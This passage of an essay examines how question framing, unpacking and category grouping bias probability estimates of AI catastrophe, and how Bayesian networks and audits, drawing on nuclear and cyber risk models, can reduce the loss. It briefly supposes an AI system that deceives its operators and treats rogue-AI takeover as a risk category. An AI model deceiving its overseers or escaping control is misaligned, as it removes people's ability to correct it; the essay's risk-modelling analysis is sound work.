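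A second study by the same team replicated the students' result. It also found that pruning the tree lowered people's estimates of the overall probability that a car would fail to start, as well as distorting the branches' shares of that total. Splitting one branch into two made that kind of failure seem more important.

The last row of the table shows what would have been consistent with the full tree, not the true rates of car trouble. People's answers to the full tree would probably have changed too if it had had ten branches.

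*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible reasons why people put too little under "all other problems". Causes that aren't on the page may not come to mind (availability). People may be unsure where a cause belongs and file it under a branch they can see, for example by counting a bad ignition switch as a battery problem (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). That trust could be quite reasonable, since a diagram from an expert is evidence about what matters, although the warning in the original instructions should have weakened that inference.

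AI risk models depend on similar residual categories, such as Kaplan and Garrick's class of "other" scenarios and the percentage point or two that Carlsmith added for catastrophes outside his six premises. The fault-tree results give reason to suspect that such allowances are too small. They can't show by how much, because nobody has experience of AI catastrophes comparable to mechanics' experience of car faults.

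### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, developed a general account of such effects. In their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has a support value s(A), which represents how strong the evidence for it seems. If either A or B must be true, but not both, the judged probability of A is

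P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Replacing a general description with a list of its parts is called *unpacking*. If A₁ and A₂ are separate possibilities that together make up A, the theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Suppose "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 9, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 10%. If spelling out takeover, misuse and lock-in in a questionnaire raises the support for catastrophe to 1.5, the judged probability rises to 1.5/10.5, or 14%. If the questionnaire instead spells out the ways things could go well, and this raises the support for "no AI catastrophe" to 12, the judged probability falls to 1/13, or 8%. A modeller can therefore push an estimate in either direction by choosing which side to describe in detail.

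Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on doctors in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", while the other half had the same list plus three more diagnoses. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

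In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged the probability of only one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must occur, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation in this case, because doctors don't need to be reminded that a patient might live for five years. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the result to attention, with each doctor giving too much weight to the named outcome and too little to the unnamed alternatives.

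The effect extended to decisions. When 148 medical students read about a patient with a fever and a headache, 20% recommended a brain scan if the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis. If the text described the same symptoms but also listed four more serious conditions, 32% did.

A total of 164% is about what the theory predicts if people give unnamed alternatives half the support they would have if named. With four equally well supported outcomes and a discount factor w for the other three, each outcome has a judged probability of

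1 / (1 + 3w).

With w = 1, each of the four probabilities is 25%, and they add up to 100%. With w = 0.5, each is 40%, and they add up to 160%.

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, found that people's probabilities exceed 100% in total by a larger amount when the evidence fits every possibility well. They told 115 Stanford students and staff only one course that each social science student at another university had taken, and asked how likely that student was to be studying economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Only seven of the 115 participants gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. Totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which seem typical of social scientists, than when it was French literature or physics.

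Koehler and colleagues explain this with a discount that depends on the support for the outcome being judged, w = 1 − b × s(A), where b is a positive constant. If b is 0.1 and each of the four subjects has a support of 2, then w is 0.8 and the probabilities add up to 118%. If better evidence raises each subject's support to 5, w falls to 0.5 and the total rises to 160%, even though the evidence does not favour any subject over the others.

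A survey could have this problem if it asked different experts how likely each of several causes was, given that an AI catastrophe had happened. A dramatic incident that seemed to involve both a technical failure and a careless company might raise the answers for both, even though the shares of all the causes must still add up to 100%. If the survey instead asked for the probability that each kind of catastrophe will happen at all, every answer could reasonably rise, because the probability of no catastrophe could fall.

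Support theory doesn't explain every result. It predicts that the probabilities people give to an event and its opposite add up to 100%. In the study of doctors, the prediction held: one group of medical students put the heart patient's chance of surviving his stay in hospital at 78%, and another group put his chance of dying at 21%. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found some pairs that added up to more than 100% and others that added up to less.

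Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, found that unpacking a category into unusual examples could lower the probability people gave it. Someone who reads "AI misuse, such as tampering with pacemakers, or any other misuse" may think of a smaller danger than someone who reads only "AI misuse".

### The pull towards equal shares

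People also tend to spread probability evenly over the categories a question presents. For instance, someone could ask whether next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of that week, or which day of that week will be the hottest. The first wording suggests two possibilities, Sunday or not Sunday, and pulls the probability people give for Sunday towards 1/2, while the second suggests seven and pulls it towards 1/7. This bias is called *partition dependence*, because the answer depends on how the question divides the possibilities.

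Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found partition dependence in five studies, meaning that the probabilities people gave depended on how the possibilities were divided into categories. They suggest that people start by giving each category an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading specialists in decision analysis showed it.

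*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such an answer as a mixture of the judge's own view and the equal share. With n categories, the judge's own probability q and a weight λ on the equal share, the answer is

p = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × q.

Suppose a judge thinks an AI catastrophe has a probability of 10% but gives half weight to an even split across the categories. With two categories, one of which is catastrophe, the judge's answer is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. With five, one of which is catastrophe, it is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. If k of the n categories are kinds of catastrophe, their probabilities add up to λk/n + (1 − λ)q, where λ is the weight on the even split and q is the probability the judge actually believes, so dividing catastrophe more finely than safety raises the total.

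| Categories on the form | Total for catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe; four kinds of good outcome | 15% |
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 30% |
| Four kinds of catastrophe; no catastrophe | 45% |

The judge's view is the same in each row, and no categories overlap. Most AI risk models resemble the last row, with several named kinds of disaster and a single category, often unstated, for everything else. The half weight given to equal shares is an assumption, and experts who know their subject well may give equal shares much less weight.

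The fault-tree data suggest that a tendency towards an even split only partly explains people's answers. On the full tree, people gave mischief 5.1%. An even split across the seven categories would give it 14.3%, so the average weight people put on an even split can't have been more than about 36%, or mischief would have received more. With that weight, the model predicts at least 35% for "all other problems" on the first pruned tree, but people gave it 14%. They must also have forgotten or discounted the missing causes, unless the pruned trees somehow made them rely much more on an even split.

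### Surveys of AI researchers

The 2023 edition of AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers shows how much wording can change forecasts. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the respondents' combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116, 69 years later.

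The respondents who forecast the automation of all occupations had first answered questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Thinking about surgeons may have reminded them of obstacles that people asked about "every task" did not think of. That would be an unpacking effect, in which spelling out what has to happen makes the whole seem harder. They may also have understood an occupation to include more than tasks, such as legal responsibility for a patient, although the question was about what machines could do and not what society would allow. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations, but anyone building a model that uses the survey's date for advanced AI has to choose between two very different dates.

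In the same survey, one group gave the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. Another group gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second probability should be no higher than the first, because it leaves out some of the ways AI could cause this outcome, such as people deliberately using AI to kill everyone.

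Naming a mechanism may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The medians probably exaggerate the difference, because many people answer in round numbers and a modest shift in answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. The means were closer, at 16% and 19%. A modeller who used the 10% for loss of control and the 5% for the total would be left with a negative probability for misuse.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, produced the opposite pattern. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1% from any cause and about 0.4% from AI. Their medians for the other named causes, such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens, were much lower, and the medians for all the named causes, including AI, added up to less than half of the total. If splitting the risk into separate causes had inflated the estimate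 for each one, the sum should have exceeded the total.

However, the medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median total, even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters each give 3% to a different cause and 0% to the other two. The median for every cause is 0%, while the median total is 3%. The tournament's forecasters also gave both the total and the parts, so they could reconcile them, which the doctors in Tel Aviv could not. The tournament did not divide extinction from AI into classes such as takeover and misuse, so its results can't show whether that division would change the total for AI.

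### How 241 language models chose a cause

Some modellers now use estimates from language models as well as from people, as SaferAI did for its models of cyberattacks. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general extinction question from the 2023 survey. The models gave a mean probability of 10.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

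Each model also had to choose exactly one of four primary causes, which Kauk presented in random order with short definitions and examples:

| Cause | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | Systems that people cannot control | 88% |
| AI race | Competition that pushes people to deploy unsafe AI or hand over control | 10% |
| Organisational risks | Accidents, leaks and poor safety culture | 1% |
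| Malicious use | People who deliberately use AI to do harm | 0% |

These shares show how often each cause came first, not how much it contributes to the risk. If a language model attributed 40% of the danger to rogue AI, 30% to racing, 20% to organisations and 10% to malicious use, it would choose rogue AI every time, and 241 such models would give rogue AI a share of 100%. Multiplying the 10% estimate by 88% therefore would not give a sound estimate of the probability of catastrophe from rogue AI, and the last row does not show that the models consider misuse harmless.

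Choosing a single cause also hides causes that act together. If a company rushes to beat a competitor, ignores its own safety staff and releases a system that deceives its operators, the resulting catastrophe involves three of the four causes. Rogue AI is more likely to be chosen in such cases because it describes the catastrophe itself, while racing and poor safety culture describe how people let it happen. Although the prompt mentioned that causes can interact, the answers record only the most important driver, as instructed. Someone who wanted to reduce the risk might learn more from the second most important cause.

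The list of causes may have influenced the probability too. Kauk used the survey question word for word, but the same message then described the four causes, with examples such as AI-assisted bioterrorism and automated warfare. Support theory predicts that such a list would raise a person's estimate. It is unclear whether language models are affected in the same way, but the possibility makes it harder to compare the models' median of 10% with the researchers' 5%.

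The 241 similar answers are not 241 independent opinions. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, researchers, polls or similar sources. Repeated runs of a model at the same reasoning setting all named the same cause in only 72% of cases, so Kauk averaged five runs.

A researcher could test the effect of the list by repeating the question without any causes, with a longer list, or with an instruction to divide 100 points among the causes. This would be cheap, since all 3,330 calls to the models cost about $35.

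### Remedies

Warning people, the simplest remedy, seems to do little. The fault-tree instructions already included a warning that the list was incomplete. In the heart-attack study, the doctors knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, but their answers still added up to 164%.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For AI, this would mean describing the ways society could prevent or contain a catastrophe as fully as the ways one could happen. The experiments show that more detailed descriptions change people's answers, but they rarely show whether the new answers are more accurate. People who disagree about AI risk will probably also disagree about what counts as balanced detail.

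Another approach is to ask for the same probability with several sets of categories. If the answers are similar, the choice of categories matters little. If they differ, averaging them doesn't remove the bias, because each answer is biased towards an equal split across the categories in its set. In the earlier example, the judge believed the probability was 10% but answered 30% with two categories and 15% with five. The average of those answers is 22.5%, more than twice what the judge believed.

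A correction formula can do better if the equal-shares model is right. The two answers differ only because the equal share is 1/2 in one case and 1/5 in the other, so

λ = (0.30 − 0.15) / (1/2 − 1/5) = 0.5,

and the judge's own view is (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 10%. *Interior Additivity* proposes a related correction, based on a property of the same model, and reports preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence.

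But such corrections are sensitive to small errors. If the judge had answered 18% instead of 15% with five categories, the formula would give a weight of 0.4 and a corrected probability of about 17%. Few people can give probabilities for AI catastrophe that are stable to within three percentage points, so an analyst would need answers from many people and would have to assume that they all rely on equal shares to a similar degree.

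Modellers can also ask for the total first and then for each category's share of it. If an expert gives a total of 12% and divides it 50%, 30% and 20% among three categories that don't overlap, the categories receive 6%, 3.6% and 2.4%. Splitting one category in two may change the shares, but it can't raise the total. The method needs an "other" category, and people may again give it too small a share.

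Asking for the total first doesn't make the total correct. In the equal-shares example, a judge who believed the probability of catastrophe was 10% would answer 30% for catastrophe and 70% for no catastrophe. These add up to 100%, so a modeller couldn't detect the error by checking for consistency. A modeller could detect it by asking a second group the same question with "no catastrophe" split into more categories, because judges with the same belief would then give a lower probability of catastrophe.

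## Ways to group factors with less loss, and how to test a grouping

Nuclear engineers have had to group far more causes than most AI risk models contain. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, published *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), a study of severe accidents at five power plants. The analysts could not follow every possible accident from start to finish, so they divided the calculation into stages. They estimated how often accidents would damage a reactor's core, how each accident would then develop, how much radioactive material would escape, and how it would affect people nearby. Between stages, they merged accidents that they expected to develop similarly from then on.

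### Grouping by what the next stage needs

NRC's *An Example Risk Calculation* traces one accident at the Surry plant in Virginia through the whole study. The smallest units are combinations of specific faults, such as two generators that fail to start and an operator who forgets to open a valve.

| Unit | Number | What its members share |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of faults | Thousands | |
| Accident sequences | Typically dozens, perhaps a hundred | The same systems fail |
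| Plant damage states | 25 | Similar conditions in the plant when water no longer covers the core |
| Groups of damage states | 7 | A similar initial event |
| Release groups | 52 | A similar threat to health and similar warning time |

The number rises from 7 to 52 because an accident can develop in many ways after the core loses its water. The analysts worked through these with a branching diagram of 71 questions, such as whether power returns before the reactor vessel breaks. They merged similar paths before estimating how much material each would release.

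Seven attributes define a plant damage state at Surry:

- whether the reactor's cooling circuit is intact
- the state of the emergency core cooling
- the state of the systems that remove heat from the containment building
- whether mains power can return
- whether the emergency water tank has emptied into the containment
- the state of the backup water supply to the steam generators
- the state of the cooling for the main pumps' seals

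The specialists who modelled the next stage chose these attributes because they knew what information their diagram required. Some of that information had not mattered earlier. For example, the analysts could calculate how often the core would be damaged without knowing about the water sprays in the containment building, but they might need to know about the sprays to predict what happened afterwards. The analysts therefore checked every combination of faults and were prepared to split one accident sequence between two damage states, although they never had to at Surry.

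An AI risk modeller could group factors by their effect on the next stage of the analysis instead of by subject. Theft of an AI model by a hacker and theft by a bribed employee can share a category if the next stage is about what the thief does with the model, but they need separate categories if it is about how soon the developer notices. A grouping loses no information about the next stage if all members of a category lead to the same probabilities there, which is the condition for a sufficient statistic.

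NRC's groups lost some information. One damage state, a fast blackout, contains three accident sequences. In the most common one, the backup water supply can last about an hour, as it does in the accident NRC traces. In another, it fails at the start. In the third, a relief valve on the reactor's cooling circuit sticks open and lets water escape, even though the damage state's code means that the circuit is intact.

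The most common sequence accounts for about 75% of the damage state's average frequency, but only 50% in the simulation run that NRC uses as its example. The next stage starts from the damage state alone, so its results can't reflect this change in the mix of sequences. As with mild and severe racing, this is harmless only if the grouped sequences behave alike.

The analysts had also dropped some details from the accident sequences earlier, such as whether a generator was under repair or failed to start, which may affect the chances of getting it running again. They also left out damage states with a frequency below one in ten million per reactor-year. Each of these is rare, but fifty states just below that limit would together be about as frequent as the fast blackout.

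A list of attributes can also be incomplete because nobody yet knows what matters. NRC reports that after its first large reactor study in the 1970s, analysts learned more about pump seal failures and about causes that disable several systems at once. A list from that time might have omitted seal cooling. AI risk modellers have much less experience, so they should expect to revise their attributes.

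### Keeping a shared driver as one node

Grouping factors by what the next stage needs doesn't by itself prevent a shared driver from distorting the result. A *Bayesian network* can help. It is a diagram of variables (nodes) joined by arrows, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it.

In the earlier example of racing and five safeguards, the modeller would draw one node for racing, with an arrow to each safeguard. With R for racing and Sᵢ for the failure of safeguard i, the probability of any combination is

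P(R, S₁, …, S₅) = P(R) × P(S₁ | R) × … × P(S₅ | R).

Racing appears only once in the network, so a change in its probability affects all five safeguards together. The network needs eleven probabilities, one for racing and two for each safeguard, while a full list for six yes-or-no variables would need 63. Five separate failure probabilities would be simpler still, but they would give the wrong chance that all the safeguards fail.

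Factors can also share a driver when their probabilities depend on the same uncertain number. NRC was unsure how often Surry's diesel generators would fail to start, so each simulation run drew one failure rate and used it for both generators in the example. The mean rate was 2.2%, and the true rate could plausibly have been three times the middle estimate. With that much uncertainty, using one rate for both generators instead of drawing two separately raises the average probability that both fail from about 0.05% to 0.08%, because a high rate makes both more likely to fail in the same run.

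A Bayesian network can still lose information if its nodes are too coarse. A node with five parents (nodes that point to it), each with three possible states, needs probabilities for 3⁵ = 243 combinations of parent states. If the modeller groups three of the parents under one intermediate node and two under another, each also with three states, this falls to 27 + 9 + 9 = 45. But each intermediate node loses information unless its states capture everything about its parents that affects the outcome.

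### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025) models its nine cyberattack scenarios with Bayesian networks. Each network multiplies the four factors in Murray and colleagues' attack chain: attackers, attempts, probability of success and damage.

The model calculates the probability of success from steps in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as initial access (getting into a network) and lateral movement (spreading through it). SaferAI generally includes a tactic as a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did, and the model multiplies these estimates.

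Some tactics are divided further into techniques, and the rule for combining the techniques' success rates depends on how the attack works. Suppose two independent techniques have success rates of 50% and 40%. If the attacker needs both to succeed, the tactic succeeds 20% of the time. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it succeeds 70% of the time. If the attacker can try only one, the rate is between 40% and 50%.

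The models use two benchmarks to represent AI capability. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench is based on 40 real software vulnerabilities. Each benchmark has one node, with arrows to all the factors that depend on it, so a more capable AI system changes those factors together. SaferAI compared a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help with two other scenarios, one in which attackers have the best AI of October 2025 and one in which they have AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks.

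Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability, and revised them after a discussion. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. For the other eight scenarios, a language model generated estimates in the roles of five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

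SaferAI then used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with values drawn at random from the ranges that experts gave. Each run takes all its values from a single expert. Suppose one expert thinks that AI doubles all four factors and another thinks that it changes none of them. The combined multiplier is then 16 for the first expert and 1 for the second, which averages 8.5. Mixing the two experts' answers factor by factor would give an average of only 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, because the first expert's high estimates would no longer always be multiplied together.

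In seven of the nine scenarios, expected annual damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI:

| Level of attacker (5 is highest) | Attack | Expected damage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and email fraud | Higher, with the largest relative rise |
| 2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Break-ins to sell access to others | Higher |
| 3 | Denial of service | Higher |
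| 3 | Ransomware against small companies | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Lower |

The two falls may be partly an artefact. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools could get in skilled attackers' way or mislead them. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the model without AI. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses a distribution with the mean

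(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose the damage without AI has a lowest value of $1 million, a most likely value of $2 million and a highest value of $9 million. The mean is $3 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $2.2 million but gives a range of only $1.5 million to $3 million, the mean falls to about $2.2 million. The expert expects AI to make a typical attack slightly worse, but the model shows that AI reduces the damage.

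The size of the increases is also uncertain. In the small-company scenario, which both groups estimated, human experts expected much larger increases in total damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If a simulated expert's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half of a human expert's, their product is an eighth of the human expert's.

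Phishing shows the largest rise, but it depends on social engineering (manipulating people), which neither benchmark tests. AI plausibly helps a good deal with writing deceptive emails, but the benchmark scores are weak evidence of how much.

### Dividing the added harm among factors

SaferAI used *Shapley values*, a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members, to estimate how much of AI's effect comes from each factor. The analyst changes the factors one at a time from their values without AI to their values with AI, and repeats this in every possible order. A factor's Shapley value is the average change in the total when that factor changes, across all orders.

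Suppose AI raises the number of attackers from 100 to 150 and the success rate from 5% to 15%. If each attacker tries once a year, the number of successful attacks rises from 5 to 22.5.

| Order of the changes | Added by more attackers | Added by a higher success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers first | 2.5 | 15 |
| Success rate first | 7.5 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 12.5 |

The two Shapley values add up to the full increase of 17.5, with 29% due to attackers and 71% due to the success rate. SaferAI does the calculation with the logarithm of the total, which turns a product into a sum and makes the order irrelevant. Each factor's value is then

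φᵢ = ln(value with AI / value without AI).

Here the values are ln 1.5 = 0.41 and ln 3 = 1.10, so the shares are 27% and 73%.

The method also reveals changes that cancel out. If AI doubles one factor and halves another, the total stays the same, but the factors have shares of +50% and −50%. An impact table with only the total would show no effect.

SaferAI found that no single factor accounted for most of AI's effect across the nine scenarios. The factor with the largest share varied by scenario but was never the number of attempts per attacker. Each share is a fraction of the change within one scenario, so a factor with a 60% share in a scenario that AI hardly affects may matter less than one with a 20% share in a scenario where damage rises sharply. Among the 14 tactics, AI helped most with initial access, execution (running malicious code) and impact (doing the final damage).

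Shapley values also don't show which defence would work best. When factors are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total, whatever its share. A company could therefore stop many attacks by blocking a step that AI doesn't make easier.

### What SaferAI's models leave out

SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so even the figures for a world without AI are uncertain. The models assume that attackers can use AI without restrictions and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. They also estimate average damage, which may give too little weight to rare but enormous losses.

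Adding up the nine results wouldn't give the total change in cyber risk either, because they leave out many attacks and may overlap. For example, the scenario about selling access includes the cost of later ransomware attacks by the buyers. SaferAI suggests linking such models in future, so that the output of one becomes the input of another.

Murray and colleagues designed the underlying method for risks from biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as cyberattacks. They don't claim that it works for more diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour market disruption.

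### The Berkeley proposal

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, also propose Bayesian networks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They want to replace company thresholds that use vague terms such as "meaningful" assistance. They would divide each threshold into variables that analysts can monitor, and connect each variable to every threat it affects. For example, a node for an AI model's autonomy could influence a node for how easily attackers can scale up.

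Their proposal allows more kinds of evidence than SaferAI's first models did, including benchmarks, simulated attacks, reports of real incidents and expert opinion. An expert's estimate can count as a set of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert estimates a 20% success rate and the modeller gives this the weight of 10 attempts, so it counts as 2 successes in 10. If real data then show 12 successes in 30 attempts, the combined estimate is 14 out of 40, or 35%.

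Jackson and colleagues point out that SaferAI's steps can only succeed or fail, which leaves out partial success. Suppose the first step of an attack succeeds fully 40% of the time and partly 30% of the time, and the second step works 80% of the time after full success and 40% after partial success. The attack then succeeds 44% of the time. A model that merges full and partial success can still reach 44% if the experts average correctly over the two. But if AI turned every partial success into a full one, the true figure would rise to 56%, while the merged model would still give 44%.

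The Berkeley network could lose information at its final node, which might have four states: low, medium, high and intolerable. The probability that risk is "intolerable" is useful to a regulator who agrees with the definition, but a regulator with a lower limit can't use it to work out the probability that risk exceeds that limit. A final node for damage in dollars or deaths would let each regulator apply its own limit. Jackson and colleagues say that networks with both categories and continuous quantities may suit the task best. They also acknowledge that what counts as intolerable is a social question, not a statistical one.

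Jackson and colleagues' work is so far mainly a research plan, with phishing as a worked example, while SaferAI has produced estimates that others can criticise. But Jackson and colleagues give more attention to testing a network once someone has built it. They suggest checking whether it covers the whole risk, whether it agrees with other evidence such as simulated attacks, and whether it would have predicted new incidents from earlier data. The last test is the most convincing, but it is hard to apply to catastrophes that have never happened.

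### Does finer division improve a forecast?

A critic who discussed the cyber models with SaferAI's team doubted that so much detail was worthwhile. The critic expected experts to forecast better if they learned what an AI model could do and then estimated its annual damage directly. They could then allow for effects that the chain leaves out, such as more criminals joining in when an attack becomes profitable, or companies improving their defences as losses grow. The critic also gave little weight to the fact that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If they agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the model's structure, which the modeller has chosen for them.

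SaferAI's team replied that experts are more likely to have the same situation in mind when questions are narrow. Two experts may answer a broad question differently because they imagine different attacks. A single total also can't show where the risk comes from, which defenders need to know. The team cited a textbook that refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence that detailed questions produce better estimates. But it accepted that these studies are old and may not apply to its models, and that combining the answers could undo the benefit. It hopes to collect both kinds of estimate and use the broad ones to correct the detailed ones.

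A simple calculation shows when division helps. Suppose a typical estimate of each factor is wrong by a factor of f, and the errors are independent. The product of n factors is then typically wrong by a factor of

f^√n.

If f is 2 and the errors are independent, an estimate from four factors is typically 4 times too high or too low, and one from ten factors about 9 times. If all the errors go in the same direction, the figures are 16 and 1,024. A direct estimate that is typically 3 times too high or too low would therefore be better than the four-factor model, even if the model's errors are independent.

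The same formula can help a modeller decide whether to split a factor. If experts are typically wrong about it by a factor of 4, splitting it in two reduces the error only if they can estimate each part to within a factor of about 2.7. They may well be able to do this for a part with good records, such as the number of ransomware attacks, but it is less likely if both parts are guesses.

Neither approach has a clear record of success in forecasting harm from AI. Garfinkel's direct estimate for power-seeking AI was about five times the product of his separate premises, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth. Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to ask for both the total and the parts, ideally from different experts, and to investigate any large gap. The critic's strongest point is about missing effects, because more precise estimates of the existing factors can't make up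 for one the model omits.

### An audit of a small model

An analyst can check an existing grouping with a spreadsheet. The example here is an invented model with three leaf factors, each scored from 0 (no problem) to 1 (worst). They are racing between developers (r), weak safety testing (t) and weak security against theft (s). The model averages racing and testing to get "control danger", and racing and security to get "misuse danger". The detailed probabilities are

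P(AI takeover) = 20% × r × t

P(misuse catastrophe) = 20% × r × s.

The audit starts with a membership table, which lists the weight of each leaf factor in each aggregate:

| Leaf factor | Control danger | Misuse danger |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weak testing | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weak security | 0 | 0.5 |

Racing is in both columns, so it is a shared driver. For a real model, two people should fill in the table separately, using the categories' definitions and not just their names. If they disagree on a cell, the category needs a clearer definition.

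Next, the analyst looks for situations with equal aggregates but different outcomes.

| Situation | Racing | Testing | Security | Both aggregates | Takeover | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |

The aggregates are identical, but each catastrophe is nearly three times as likely in situation B. If a real model can run simulations, the analyst can sort thousands of simulated worlds by their aggregate scores and see how much the outcome varies among worlds with the same scores. If the model has no formula for the outcome, the analyst can describe two worlds with the same scores in full and ask experts which is more dangerous.

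The analyst then tries a different grouping. Suppose racing stays separate and the other two factors are averaged into "weak safeguards", w = (t + s)/2. The two probabilities add up to

20% × r × (t + s) = 40% × r × w.

This gives 3.6% for situation A and 10% for situation B, both exactly right. The new grouping has two numbers, like the old one, but keeps the sum exact. It doesn't show how the sum is split between the two catastrophes. If testing in situation B were 0.9 and security 0.1, racing and weak safeguards would both still be 0.5 and the sum would still be 10%, but takeover would have a probability of 9% and misuse 1%. A funder choosing between testing and security would need the separate scores.

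The fourth check is to change one leaf factor and trace every path from it to the outcome. Suppose a treaty lowers racing in situation B from 0.5 to 0.4, and developers use the extra time to improve testing, which lowers the testing score from 0.5 to 0.45.

| Path | Change in the sum |
|---|---|
| Less racing, so takeover is less likely | −1.0 percentage points |
| Less racing, so misuse is less likely | −1.0 |
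| Less racing, so testing improves and takeover is less likely | −0.4 |
| All paths | −2.4 |

Improving testing alone by the same 0.1 would lower the sum by 1 point. Racing and testing have equal weights in control danger, but the treaty lowers the sum by more than twice as much. An analyst who followed only the direct path from racing to takeover would miss more than half of the treaty's effect.

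Finally, the analyst gives the total risk as a range, because some catastrophes could count as both takeover and misuse. In situation B, the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 5% and 10%. After the treaty, takeover has a probability of 3.6% and misuse 4%, so the total is between 4% and 7.6%. If society's limit were 8%, a regulator couldn't tell whether situation B was acceptable without studying the overlap. With the treaty, the total would be below the limit however much the two overlapped, if the formulas were right and the list of catastrophes was complete.
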